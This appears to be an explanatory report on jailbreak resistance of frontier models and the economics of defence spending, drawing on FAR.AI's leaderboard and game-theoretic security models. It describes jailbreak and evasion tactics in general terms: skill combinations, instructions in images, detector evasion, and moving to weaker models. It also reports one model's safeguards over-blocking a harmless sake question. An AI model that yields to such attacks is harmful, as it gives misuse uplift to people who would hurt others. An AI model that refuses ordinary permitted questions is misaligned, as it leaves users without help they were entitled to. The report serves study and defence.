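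Three automated evaluators checked whether each answer complied, addressed the original request, and contained enough of the harmful details on a list written for that request. This avoids counting answers that sound cooperative but contain nothing useful. Without any jailbreak, the models refused almost all of the 360 requests. Even with ten tries at each, Grok 4.5 answered 15, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none.

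The attacks produced much larger differences:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | none found; estimate above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | none found; estimate above $14,200 |

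Expertise made a large difference against the two weaker models. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 2% and 46%. The expert's attacks did best in the same domains as the random ones, so the expert mainly exploited the same weak points more effectively.

A newer model was not always safer. The expert found ten universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for its successor, Grok 4.5. But in each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. In tests two weeks earlier, FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

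### How far to trust the zeros and the prices

The results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro look reliable. Members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand and found that the evaluators had wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, an error rate that could hardly account for a 75% success rate.

The evaluators also missed 23.6% of the real successes, which makes the zeros less certain. If they missed successes at that rate for every attack, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology they missed a third, so even an attack that worked on every request would score about 67% on average and usually fall below 75%. The misses are probably not spread evenly across attacks, since the evaluation found ten biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3.

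There is separate evidence that biology is better defended. Systems outside the models blocked more than 80% of the plain biological requests to Grok 4.5 and nearly all of those to Gemini 3.1 Pro before either model began to answer. Gemini's systems blocked almost no requests in the other domains. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that developers worked on biology first, and that dangerous questions are easier to separate from harmless ones in that field.

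The $58 and $278 figures are averages, calculated by dividing the cost of all the random attacks on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. FAR.AI also estimated what an attacker who needs only one universal jailbreak would pay. This attacker takes candidates in random order, drops those that fail a test on eight requests, and tries the rest on about 100. In this estimate, variations on one idea carry less weight than the same number of different ideas.

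| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | none found | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | none found | $393 | $316 | $581 |

The two methods can give different results for which domain is weakest. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists cyber as the cheapest domain for Grok 4.5, at $24. By the second method, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which a universal jailbreak was found. Near-duplicates among the cyber jailbreaks may explain part of this difference. When Timm and colleagues varied the method's settings, the prices changed considerably but the ranking of the models did not.

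The launch statement also overstates one result by saying that $58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain. The technical report counts an attack as universal if it works in a single domain, and it found no universal attack on Grok 4.5 in biology.

The $14,200 comes from the same 3/n rule as the bound for clean tests. If none of 1,000 random attacks is universal, testers can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of such attacks are. An attacker would then have to try at least 333 on average to find one, and FAR.AI multiplies such a number by the cost of testing each candidate. Since this is an average, a lucky attacker could pay much less. If exactly 0.3% of the attacks were universal, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one in the first 100.

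The figure also seems too high for an attacker who tests efficiently. Dropping weak candidates after eight requests cut the estimated price for Grok 4.5 by a factor of five to seven in the domains where FAR.AI found jailbreaks. But the report gives the same $14,200 with or without this step, although dropping failures early should save the most money when nearly every candidate fails. The figure is safer to read as a sign that this search found no jailbreaks than as a minimum price.

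These prices cover only the model's answers, not labour, and apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. An ordinary criminal would have to build something similar, while an expert may need far fewer attempts. Gleave estimates that a determined expert could break the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models within weeks, but it is hard to compare weeks of work with a price that covers only computing.

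FAR.AI also didn't check whether the answers were correct or how much they would help an attacker. A jailbreak can make a model less accurate. Gleave cites a study in which accuracy fell by up to 92%, and newer work by Anthropic researchers in which recent models lost almost no accuracy. He advises against relying on this loss of accuracy for safety. Using the price of an attack to estimate expected harm also requires some idea of how many people would pay it and what they could do with the answers.

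### A minimum standard

Developers have mostly used their own methods to measure their safeguards. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models. FAR.AI developed its Minimal Standard for Safeguards to address this. Under version 1.0, no known or easily found version of the attacks in its collection should reliably get usable help in any of the five domains.

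If a model fails the standard, its developer has not matched defences that competitors already use and have described publicly. FAR.AI therefore considers the standard achievable without new research, though passing it does not certify a model as secure. It recommends defences that include monitoring a model's written reasoning and internal activity, filtering both requests and answers, and training the model to put its developer's instructions ahead of a user's. It also advises developers to test combinations of attacks, because a model may resist each attack alone but not several together.

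Layers of defence help most when they fail on different attacks. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks let through 0.1% if their failures are independent, but 10% if they all miss the same attacks. Gleave warns that monitoring a model's internal activity can make failures overlap more, because several defences may then depend on the same signals. If limited to one layer, he would choose a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, because even a jailbroken model usually writes down what it is about to do.

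The standard applies the same 75% threshold to explosives and biological weapons, although the worst outcomes differ greatly in scale. An attack that works on 70% of biological requests does not count, even though an attacker may need only a few answers. The standard also sets a minimum for static attacks only. Methods that search against a live model can do better against strong safeguards, but FAR.AI left them out because running them on so many requests would cost too much.

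A developer could also meet the standard by refusing too much, and FAR.AI did not measure how often the models refused harmless questions. Anthropic's outer safeguards blocked every plain harmful request to Claude Fable 5 before it reached the model, but Gleave says that when he asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it classified the question as biology and switched him to a weaker model. GPT-5.6 Sol's corresponding safeguards blocked under 3% of plain chemical requests, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it either, so blocking that many requests before they reach the model does not seem essential.

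*Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced a safety index on 1 December that scores how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index includes a test of whether models still refuse harmful requests under common attacks.

The FAR.AI figures describe the models of July 2026, and some of the companies have since released new ones. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 1.4% for chemical weapons. If every attempt had the same 5.7% chance, there would be a 44% chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeded. The true figure is probably lower, because some requests are harder than others. These rates don't show whether either model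 would pass FAR.AI's test, which looks for one attack that works on most requests.

### Attackers who move to the weakest model

FAR.AI argues that an attacker refused by one model will try another, so overall security depends on the weakest advanced model within reach. If any of the four models could give the answer an attacker wants, the attacker need only pay the lowest of the four prices, which is $58 for Grok 4.5. Fixing Grok 4.5 would raise that minimum to $278, but raising the price of attacking the strongest model from $14,000 to $140,000 would not change it.

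The tests show that the price gap exists, but they did not observe any attackers. The claim that attackers will move to weaker models is therefore an inference, though a plausible one for attackers who already have accounts with several companies. But *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also describes how attackers may give up, settle for something less harmful, or be noticed by a security team before they find a weak model. Every failed attempt at a well-defended company makes them easier to notice, so strong safeguards can have some value even when a weaker model is available.

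The model that is cheapest to break may also be less capable, and so unable to do what the attacker needs. An attacker can get the answer to a simple question from many sources, including other models and the open literature, but only one or two models may be able to help with a long and difficult project. The comparison should therefore include only models that could give the same uplift. FAR.AI's figures can't be used to make that comparison, because the tests did not measure how good the answers were.

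All four models on the leaderboard run on their developers' computers, but attackers can also download open-weight models, run them without the developer's filters or account monitoring, and change how the models generate answers. *Security Stress Test* (2026), a FAR.AI evaluation of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reports success rates of 98% to 100% for low-skill attackers in every domain tested. A public jailbreak for the previous version worked unchanged. Gleave says FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break an open-weight model, and plans to add such models to the leaderboard once there is a fair standard for them.

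He expects that if every American developer adopted the best current safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China. For any harmful task those models can already do, better safeguards on Claude or GPT would then mainly change which model attackers use. The safeguards prevent the most damage on tasks that only the best-defended models can do, and there are fewer of those tasks as open-weight models improve.

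## How much to spend on defence when the attacker responds

What a jailbreak costs an attacker affects how many people will attempt one, and so how much a developer should spend on preventing it. Economists modelled this kind of decision for ordinary computer security long before anyone applied such models to AI. Their models show how much defence should grow with the stakes, and that in some cases it should not grow.

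### Spending against a fixed threat

The standard model comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. A firm would lose L dollars if an attack on its information succeeded. Without extra spending, the attack succeeds with probability p, so the expected loss is pL. Spending z dollars lowers the probability to S(z). The firm chooses z to maximise the expected loss it avoids, minus the money it spends:

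(p − S(z)) × L − z

Each extra dollar reduces the probability by less than the one before, so the firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces expected loss by exactly one dollar. If even the first dollar reduces it by less than that, the firm should spend nothing.

Suppose a successful attack would cost a firm $400,000 (L) and has a 50% probability (p) if the firm spends nothing on defence. Suppose also that the first $100,000 of spending would halve that probability, following the curve S(z) = p/(1 + z/100,000), where z is the amount spent in dollars. The expected loss without defence is $200,000, but the best amount to spend is only about $41,000, which lowers the probability to 35%. Spending $200,000 would lower it to 17% but leave the firm worse off than spending nothing. If p were 25% or less, the best amount to spend would be zero.

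Gordon and Loeb found that for two broad families of curves relating spending to the probability of loss, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. The bound is easiest to derive when each dollar removes the same small fraction h of the remaining probability. The firm should then stop when the remaining expected loss is 1/h, because at that point another dollar of spending avoids only a dollar of loss. If the original expected loss is pL and x = hpL, reaching that point costs ln(x)/h, which is a share ln(x)/x of the original expected loss. This share peaks at 1/e, when x = e. The firm then spends 37% of the expected loss and is left with another 37% as remaining risk. When x is 100, the best amount is under 5% of the expected loss.

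In one of the two families, highly vulnerable information is very expensive to protect. With a loss of $400,000 and Gordon and Loeb's example settings, the firm should spend nothing if p is below about 12% or above about 70%. More vulnerability can therefore justify less spending, because the right amount depends on how much the money would reduce the expected loss.

*Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023) cites proofs by Baryshnikov and Lelarge that the 37% ceiling holds whenever no dollar removes a larger percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, however, Willemson constructed curves of remaining risk against spending that meet all of Gordon and Loeb's original conditions but justify spending up to 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical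 condition raised the limit to almost 100%. For example, if a defence removes risk almost in proportion to its cost, and removes all of it for slightly less than the expected loss, the firm should buy the whole defence. Large fixed costs can also justify spending above the 37% ceiling.

Willemson points out that there is no reason to assume any of Gordon and Loeb's curves describes a real system. The 37% figure is therefore a poor budgeting rule for AI, where nobody has measured the curve. Other models also have a spending threshold. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a firm spends nothing on AI-specific defence until the AI's capability multiplied by the size of a breach loss exceeds 1. Above that point, the best spending per unit of AI deployed is the square root of that product, minus 1. A product of 4 justifies one unit of defence, and a product of 16 justifies three.

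### Attackers who can try again

Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that their model leaves out how attackers change strategy when a firm improves its security. Ebel and Mitra add an attacker by adapting a Cold War model of weapons deployment. In their model, the attacker sees how well the system is defended and then decides how many attempts to make, at a fixed cost each. Attacking is not worthwhile if the chance of success per attempt is no more than roughly the cost of an attempt divided by the value of the prize. Ebel and Mitra call the defence spending needed to reach this point the price of deterrence.

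In one example, the attacker's prize and the defender's loss are both 10, and each attempt costs the attacker 1. If the defender spends nothing, each attempt has a 75% chance of success and the attacker makes about 1.9 attempts on average. As the defender spends more, the number of attempts rises to a peak of 3.7 at spending of 2.15, then falls to zero at 6.9. Between no spending and 2.15, the chance of a breach falls from 93% to 63% even though the number of attempts nearly doubles, so a rise in attacks does not prove that a defence is failing.

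Deterrence is the defender's best choice in this example, even though it costs 69% of the possible loss. If the defender used Gordon and Loeb's formula with the same curve, it would spend only 1.7, but its spending and expected loss would total 8.6 after the attacker responded. Ebel and Mitra find that the best amount to spend can approach the whole possible loss. It can also change abruptly. With one of their curves, the defender should pay for full deterrence if the system starts out fairly secure, but spend nothing if it starts out slightly more vulnerable.

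### A race to find the weakness

Majumdar and Chavan's coverage theorem gives conditions under which repeated repair eventually stops every attack. They also modelled how much it is worth spending to find and repair weaknesses. In their game, an attacker and a defender both search for the same weakness. The defender first chooses a discovery rate m, which depends on spending on automated tests and red teams, and a repair rate μ, which depends on spending on incident response. The attacker sees these choices and then chooses a search effort a.

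Each unit of effort costs the attacker c and adds r to the attacker's own discovery rate. If the defender finds the weakness first, the attacker gets nothing. If the attacker finds it first, which happens with probability ra/(ra + m), the attacker gains v per unit of time until the defender repairs the damage. Repair takes 1/μ on average, so the attacker's expected profit is

(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − ca

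To find the best effort, consider what one more unit adds. It raises the expected gain by vrm/(μ(ra + m)²) and costs c. The attacker keeps adding effort until these are equal, which happens when

ra + m = √(vrm/(cμ))

As a rises from zero, the gain from further effort only falls. If the first unit of effort is not worth its cost, no later one is either. That first unit brings in vr/(μm), so the attacker stays away when

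m × μ ≥ vr/c

The product of the discovery and repair rates must therefore be at least vr/c. A more valuable target or a more efficient attacker raises this threshold, and more expensive attacks lower it. Below the threshold, the chance of compromise is

1 − √(mμ/(vr/c))

### The game in numbers

Suppose the repair rate is fixed at 1, v is 100, r is 0.1 and c is 1. The threshold vr/c is then 10. The defender already has a discovery rate of 1 and can buy more at a price of 1 per unit. If a compromise costs the defender L per unit of time, the defender wants to minimise

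(m − 1) + L × (1 − √(m/10))

One more unit of discovery avoids L/(2√(10m)) of expected loss. Setting this equal to the price gives m = L²/40. The defender buys nothing if this value is below 1, and only enough to reach 10 if it is above 10.

| Loss rate L | Best discovery rate | Extra spending | Chance of compromise | Expected loss | Expected loss with no extra spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
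| 5 | 1 | 0 | 68% | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 50% | 5.0 | 6.8 |
| 15 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 25% | 3.8 | 10.3 |
| 20 | 10 | 9 | 0% | 0 | 13.7 |
| 40 | 10 | 9 | 0% | 0 | 27.4 |

Extra spending starts once the loss rate L passes about 6.3. Doubling L then quadruples the best discovery rate, until L reaches 20 and the attacker gives up. Beyond that point, spending stops rising however large the loss becomes because, as with Willemson's curves, a finite amount of money removes the whole risk. At L = 20 the defender spends 66% of the expected loss, well above Gordon and Loeb's ceiling.

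Cheaper attacks can make defence less worthwhile. Suppose automation cuts the attacker's cost per unit of effort from 1 to 0.1. The threshold rises from 10 to 100, so deterrence now costs 99. Although its stakes have not changed, a defender with a loss rate of 20 should then cut its spending on extra discovery from 9 to nothing and accept a 90% chance of compromise, with an expected loss of 18. It should look for other ways to limit the damage, or reconsider whether to run the system.

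Faster repair can limit the damage. If it costs the same per unit as discovery, the defender with a loss rate of 20 can deter the attacker by spending 4.3 instead of 9, raising both the discovery and repair rates to about 3.2. The defender with a loss rate of 5, for whom extra discovery was not worth buying, should still spend about 1 on faster repair. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's examples, paying for both left the chance of compromise at 58%, the same as paying for discovery alone, but cut the expected time under compromise by more than half.

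Repair helps only when damage builds up over time, as when an intruder stays inside a company's network. If an attacker gets everything at once, for example by stealing a file or obtaining instructions for a weapon, closing the hole afterwards doesn't undo the damage or reduce the attacker's gain. The attacker's prize is then a fixed sum V, and the defender needs a discovery rate of at least Vr/c, however fast the repairs are.

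Majumdar and Chavan chose illustrative numbers and did not calibrate them to real attacks. Applying the model to a deployed system would require estimates of what attackers gain and how productively they search. Jailbreak prices like those on FAR.AI's leaderboard provide some evidence about the cost of searching, but not about what a successful attack is worth to the attacker.

### Diminishing returns

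In Majumdar and Chavan's game, each further unit of discovery costs the same but reduces the chance of compromise by less. The reduction is about 12 percentage points per unit as the discovery rate rises from 1 to 2.5, and about 6 per unit as it rises from 5 to 10.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, give a different reason why defence gets harder. Their attacker hides a harmful request using one or more "skills", such as role play, metaphor or a little-used language. The defender has a limited budget to divide among combinations of requests and skills. Suppose there is one harmful request, and one unit of budget fully protects against one combination of skills. The attacker picks the weakest combination, so the defender does best to spread the budget evenly. With a budget of B and N combinations, attacks succeed at a rate of

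1 − B/N

An attacker who has ten skills and uses one at a time has ten possible attacks, so a defence budget that covers nine of them stops 90%. The ten skills also form 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, so the same budget stops only 20% of attacks that use two skills and 7.5% of those that use three.

This calculation assumes that protecting against one combination doesn't help against any other, which is too pessimistic. In a more realistic version, Wu and colleagues let protection carry over partly to similar attacks. They prove that the defender's best achievable coverage is then a concave function of the budget, so each extra unit adds no more than the previous one did. They call this diminishing returns and suggest that it explains why safety improvements level off in practice. But the proof also allows constant returns, and in the simpler game each unit of budget stops the same share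 of attacks until the budget runs out. The proof doesn't show how quickly returns diminish for any real model.

Wu and colleagues' experiments suggest that the number of combinations matters less than the simple formula implies. Against GPT-3.5 with filters around it, the share of attempts that got a helpful answer past the filters rose from 20% with two available skills to 45% with ten. Combining two skills raised it only to 50%. Hiding a request more deeply can also make the answer less useful, and they prove that if usefulness eventually falls to zero, there is a limit to how many skills an attacker should combine. They advise defenders to focus on high-risk groups of attacks and on protections that work against many attacks.

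They also propose misleading the attacker by appearing to accept a harmful request but returning a harmless, uninformative answer, so that the attacker wastes effort on a weakness that does not exist. In terms of Majumdar and Chavan's game, this lowers r, the attacker's productivity, and reduces the spending needed for deterrence. It works only if the attacker can't tell that the answers are useless. It also harms honest users whom the filter misjudges, because they may not realise that they have received a poor answer.

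The unit price of defence can determine whether deterrence is worthwhile. If new kinds of attack double the price of discovery in the example above, the defender with a loss rate of 20 should no longer pay for deterrence. Its best discovery rate falls from 10 to 2.5, and its chance of compromise rises from zero to 50%.

### When other people bear the loss

A firm that follows these models will weigh only its own losses, so it can spend too little on defence even when it calculates its own interests correctly. Suppose a compromise costs society 20 per unit of time, but the firm bears only 5 of that. The table shows that the firm should buy no extra discovery. The chance of compromise then remains 68%, and society's expected loss is 13.7. Society would be better off if the firm spent 9 to deter the attacker, but this would save the firm only 3.4.

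AI companies may often be in this position. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many of the potential harms from AI affect third parties, and companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are widespread, delayed or hard to trace. In one of its examples, a system generates intimate images of people without their consent, and those people suffer the psychological and social harm. The report also warns that a company that invests heavily in safety may fall behind less cautious competitors.

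The usual economic remedy is to make the firm liable for the whole loss. A firm that expects to pay 20 would choose to spend 9 without a regulator telling it how. But if victims can prove who was responsible in only a quarter of cases, the firm's expected payment is still 5 and it still spends nothing on defence. If the firm can pay only 10 before going bankrupt, it will spend 1.5 and accept a 50% chance of compromise.

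*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models an AI provider that charges other firms by the token for access to its model. Making the provider liable for accidents can leave everyone's safety investment and profits unchanged, because the provider passes the cost on through higher fees. This result comes from one market model, and a provider might respond differently if it faced stronger competition or its customers could leave.

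A regulator could instead require a minimum level of defence. This works even if victims can't trace the harm or the firm couldn't afford to compensate them, and it puts careful firms at less of a disadvantage because their competitors must meet the same standard. But the right level is hard to choose. If the regulator requires a discovery rate of 10 but attackers value the target twice as much as it thought, the chance of compromise is 29% instead of zero. An imperfect minimum can still achieve most of the benefit. In the original example, requiring a rate of only 5 would cost 4 and reduce society's expected loss from 13.7 to 5.9, achieving about 82% of the net benefit of full deterrence.

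Society may also gain less from deterrence than the example suggests, because the calculation leaves out attackers who move to a weaker competitor or an open-weight model.

### Losses without a price

Some losses are too large, uncertain or permanent for anyone to estimate convincingly. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses from their model, partly because it assumes the firm cares only about the average outcome. A firm that could not survive a loss should spend more than the average loss justifies.

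Uncertainty about the loss L matters less when the attacker can be deterred, because the owner only has to judge whether L passes the threshold, which is much easier than estimating its size. In the example, an owner who knows only that L is between 20 and 20 million should spend 9 wherever L falls in that range. If L has a 90% chance of being 5 and a 10% chance of being 500, its average is 54.5, so deterrence is still the best choice.

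Uncertainty about the attacker is harder to deal with. If the deterrence threshold could be anywhere from 5 to 20, a cautious owner could buy a discovery rate of 20 at a cost of 19. When L is 20, that is more than the highest expected loss without extra spending, 15.5. When L is 1,000, that expected loss could be as high as 776, so 19 looks cheap. Precaution therefore makes most sense when the possible loss is far larger than the cost of preventing it.

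Wu and colleagues recommend similar caution in estimating how common each harmful aim is. They argue that defenders should treat the number of attempts they observe as a minimum, since disguised ones are easy to miss, and should give extra weight to rare but severe risks. Their proof shows only that overestimating the frequency of every aim never makes the calculated risk too low. It doesn't determine how much extra weight to give the rare but severe risks, and inflating all the estimates by the same factor would not help a defender decide which risks to tackle first.

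### Attackers who ignore the cost

A government, or someone with a strong grievance, may keep attacking after it stops being profitable. Ebel and Mitra leave such attackers for future work and suggest planning for the worst case. Majumdar and Chavan's formula for the chance of compromise still applies if the attacker's effort is fixed. For example, if the attacker searches at a rate of ra = 2.5 whatever the defender does, a defender with a discovery rate of 10, which would have driven away the profit-seeking attacker, still faces a 20% chance of compromise.

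Against this attacker, the best discovery rate is

√(L × 2.5) − 2.5

as long as that is above the existing rate of 1. For a loss rate of 20, this is 4.6, less than the 10 needed for deterrence, and it leaves a 35% chance of compromise. For a loss rate of 2,000, it is 68, with a 3.5% chance of compromise. Spending now keeps rising with the stakes, and the risk never reaches zero.

Defence and expected losses can then cost more than the system is worth. With a loss rate of 2,000, even the best choice costs about 138 in total, roughly half spending and half expected loss. If the system's benefits to its owner and everyone else are less than 138, the owner should not run it.

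## Commercial classifiers where errors are cheap

Economic models of security usually treat defence as a monetary expense, but defending a classifier also tends to make it less accurate on ordinary inputs, even if nobody ever attacks it. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that this loss of accuracy is too great for most companies and that cheaper measures outside the model can deal with most of the risk.

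### When robust training pays

Their model compares an ordinary classifier with one trained to resist attacks. Attackers control a share p of the inputs. An error on an attacked input costs c_a, and an error on an ordinary input costs c_n. The ordinary classifier has accuracy A, and robust training lowers it by z. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary classifier succeeds, while the robust one gets attacked inputs wrong only as often as ordinary ones. Robust training then breaks even when

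p × c_a × (A − z) = (1 − p) × c_n × z

Robust training is worthwhile when the loss from the attacks it stops exceeds the cost of the ordinary errors it adds. If both kinds of error cost the same, the break-even point is z = pA, where z is the accuracy lost to robust training, p is the share of inputs that come from attackers, and A is the accuracy before robust training. For a classifier with 95% accuracy and attackers behind 1% of its inputs, robust training is worthwhile only if accuracy stays above 94.05%.

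The assumption about the robust classifier is generous, since real ones still fail often under attack. Suppose, for illustration, that robust training raises the ordinary error rate from 5% to 13% and cuts failures under attack from 100% to 45%. Suppose also that a firm classifies a million inputs a year, of which one in 10,000 is an attack. Robust training would then prevent 55 errors under attack each year and add about 80,000 ordinary ones. It would save money only if an error under attack cost more than about 1,450 times as much as an ordinary one, or about $145 if an ordinary error costs ten cents.

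The answer depends heavily on how common attacks are. With the same illustrative error rates, the break-even points are:

| Share of inputs attacked | Break-even cost of an attacked error (ordinary error = 1) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,450 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 145 |
| 1 in 100 | 14 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.3 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.15 |

These figures leave out the cost of training. Raff and colleagues estimate that training a robust model takes 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary one, and the firm pays for this again whenever it retrains. If both kinds of error cost c, and the robust model costs D more per prediction, robust training is worthwhile only when c × (pA − z) is greater than D. If the accuracy loss z exceeds pA, robust training is not worthwhile at any value of c.

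Errors caused by attackers often cost far more than ordinary errors. If a bank's model wrongly approves an ordinary applicant for a loan, the borrower may still repay it, voluntarily or under a court order. A fraudster may already have moved the money to a country that won't help recover it. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, which could justify robust training even when attacks are rare.

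### Attackers who respond to the defence

Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, let the attacker decide whether to attack. Their condition for a worthwhile attack is like Ebel and Mitra's, but adds a penalty for failing. The success rate must be above

(cost per attempt + penalty for failing) / (reward for succeeding + penalty for failing)

If an attempt costs $1, a success brings $100 and failure carries no penalty, attacking is profitable at any success rate above 1%. A robust classifier that cuts the success rate from 100% to 45% would not deter this attacker. If each failure carried a $100 penalty, attacking would be profitable only above 50.5%, and the same classifier would deter the attacker.

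Samsinger and colleagues think that penalties and costs are close to zero in practice, so attackers will attack as often as they can. The defender's choice then depends on the largest share of inputs that attackers can control. If ordinary and attacked errors cost the same, the defender should leave the classifier alone when that share is no more than

accuracy lost on ordinary inputs / (accuracy lost on ordinary inputs + accuracy gained on attacked inputs)

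For the illustrative classifier, the threshold is 8/(8 + 55), or about 13%. For two published defences of CIFAR-10 classifiers, the thresholds are about 17% and 10%. Samsinger and colleagues suggest that the real share may be as low as 1%. These thresholds assume equal costs, so they can't be used for something like bank fraud, but the assumption seems reasonable for a service that sorts holiday photographs.

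### What attackers do in practice

Robust training also helps only against the kind of attack the developer trained for. Gilmer and colleagues, who criticised defence research for studying attackers that matched no real threat, point out that an attacker can submit unaltered inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. A defence that raises the error rate on such inputs makes this easier. Against the illustrative classifier, the attacker would need about 20 tries on average before robust training and about eight afterwards.

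They also tested a handwritten-digit classifier that nobody had yet fooled with the small changes it was trained to resist. Drawing a random line across a digit fooled it after a median of six attempts, although a person could still read the digit.

Criminals seem to prefer crude methods. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study by Apruzzese and colleagues of phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector. In 100 suspicious examples, the attackers had cropped, masked or stretched company logos. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reports that none had used a published attack algorithm. If the 100 were representative, up to about 3% of such pages could still have used one.

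Bullwinkel and colleagues, on Microsoft's red team, similarly found that simple techniques often worked as well as attacks that compute gradients, the calculation behind the panda image, and sometimes better. One model that usually refused illegal requests in text often complied when the same instructions appeared in a picture. These findings are evidence of which attacks work, but they don't measure how often criminals use them. Gradient attacks also usually need full access to the model, which few commercial products provide.

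*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still considers gradient attacks on network intrusion detectors impractical. An intruder normally can't inspect or query the detector, and many of its input measurements depend on one another, so changing one disturbs others. The paper therefore considers most defences against such attacks more burdensome than their benefits justify.

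Raff and colleagues reviewed eight supposedly real-world cases and found that many were demonstrations by researchers. The main exception was a fraud against a Chinese government tax system. Criminals obtained $77 million by passing a face check with stolen photographs and deepfakes, without subtly altering any pixels. Raff and colleagues suggest that fingerprints, or a cryptographic key issued in person, would have been a better defence than a more robust face classifier.

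The shortage of known attacks is only limited evidence that attacks are rare, because few companies look for them and those that don't look will have none to report. Raff and colleagues cite a survey in which only six of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to robust machine learning.

### Cheaper defences

Many evasion attacks require the attacker to try an input, see the result and adjust. A service can slow this down by limiting queries per account. If an attack takes 63 queries and each account can make ten a day, an attacker with one account needs a week. Requiring a credit card to sign up makes opening many accounts more expensive, but it also puts off some honest customers.

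Query logs can reveal an attack in progress because successive attempts tend to look alike. Eykholt and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with an attack that uses only the classifier's answers. Without monitoring, the attack succeeded in all 100 trials, after an average of 63 queries against an ordinary classifier and 72 against a robustly trained one. With a detector that compared each query with the previous 50 and blocked the attacker after a close match, the attack succeeded in only 24 trials against the ordinary classifier and 13 against the robust one. Monitoring the ordinary classifier was therefore much more effective than robust training alone, and it did not reduce accuracy.

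The detector raised no false alarms on more than 130,000 test images and voice recordings. Real customers might set it off more often, for example by uploading several shots of the same scene. Attackers who sent enough harmless queries between their attempts to fill the detector's memory got past it almost every time, though at greater expense. Attackers could also spread their attempts over several accounts, so the owner has to compare queries across customers. Comparing queries doesn't stop attackers who build their own copy of the model and search for weaknesses there. Researchers did this to Proofpoint's spam filter after finding that the company included the filter's scores in email headers.

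Human review can leave an attacker with little to gain. Gilmer and colleagues discuss a driver who alters a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it. A person can check the photograph, and anyone wrongly fined can contest the fine. Review can also cap the loss. In the ten-cent example, robust training pays for itself at a loss of $145, but a fooled classifier alone can't lose that much if staff must approve every payment above $100. The staff have to be able to recognise the fraud, and their time may cost more than the fraud would.

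Retraining can make an attack stop working before the attacker has used it much. Raff and colleagues suggest that even quarterly retraining helps, and cite a study in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) also describes attacks as least practical against detectors that keep changing. But attacks that work on one model often work on similar ones, so retraining on nearly the same data may not remove the weakness.

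Owners also need some evidence that attacks are as rare as they assume. Raff and colleagues recommend that every owner have people check a random sample of predictions, whether or not attacks are a concern. By the 3/n rule, finding no attacks in 1,000 inputs rules out only rates above 0.3%. At that rate, robust training would be worthwhile once an attacked error cost about 48 times as much as an ordinary one. Establishing a rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 checks, and even then the checkers may not recognise a well-disguised attack.

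### Spam and fraud

Spam filters and fraud detectors are the hardest test for the claim that most classifiers need no robust training, because people attack them all the time. If half of all incoming email is spam from senders trying to evade the filter, the table implies that robust training is worthwhile as long as letting a spam message through is at least 0.15 times (about one-seventh) as bad as blocking a genuine one. That condition may not be met even at this attack rate, because losing an important email can be far worse than having to delete an unwanted one.

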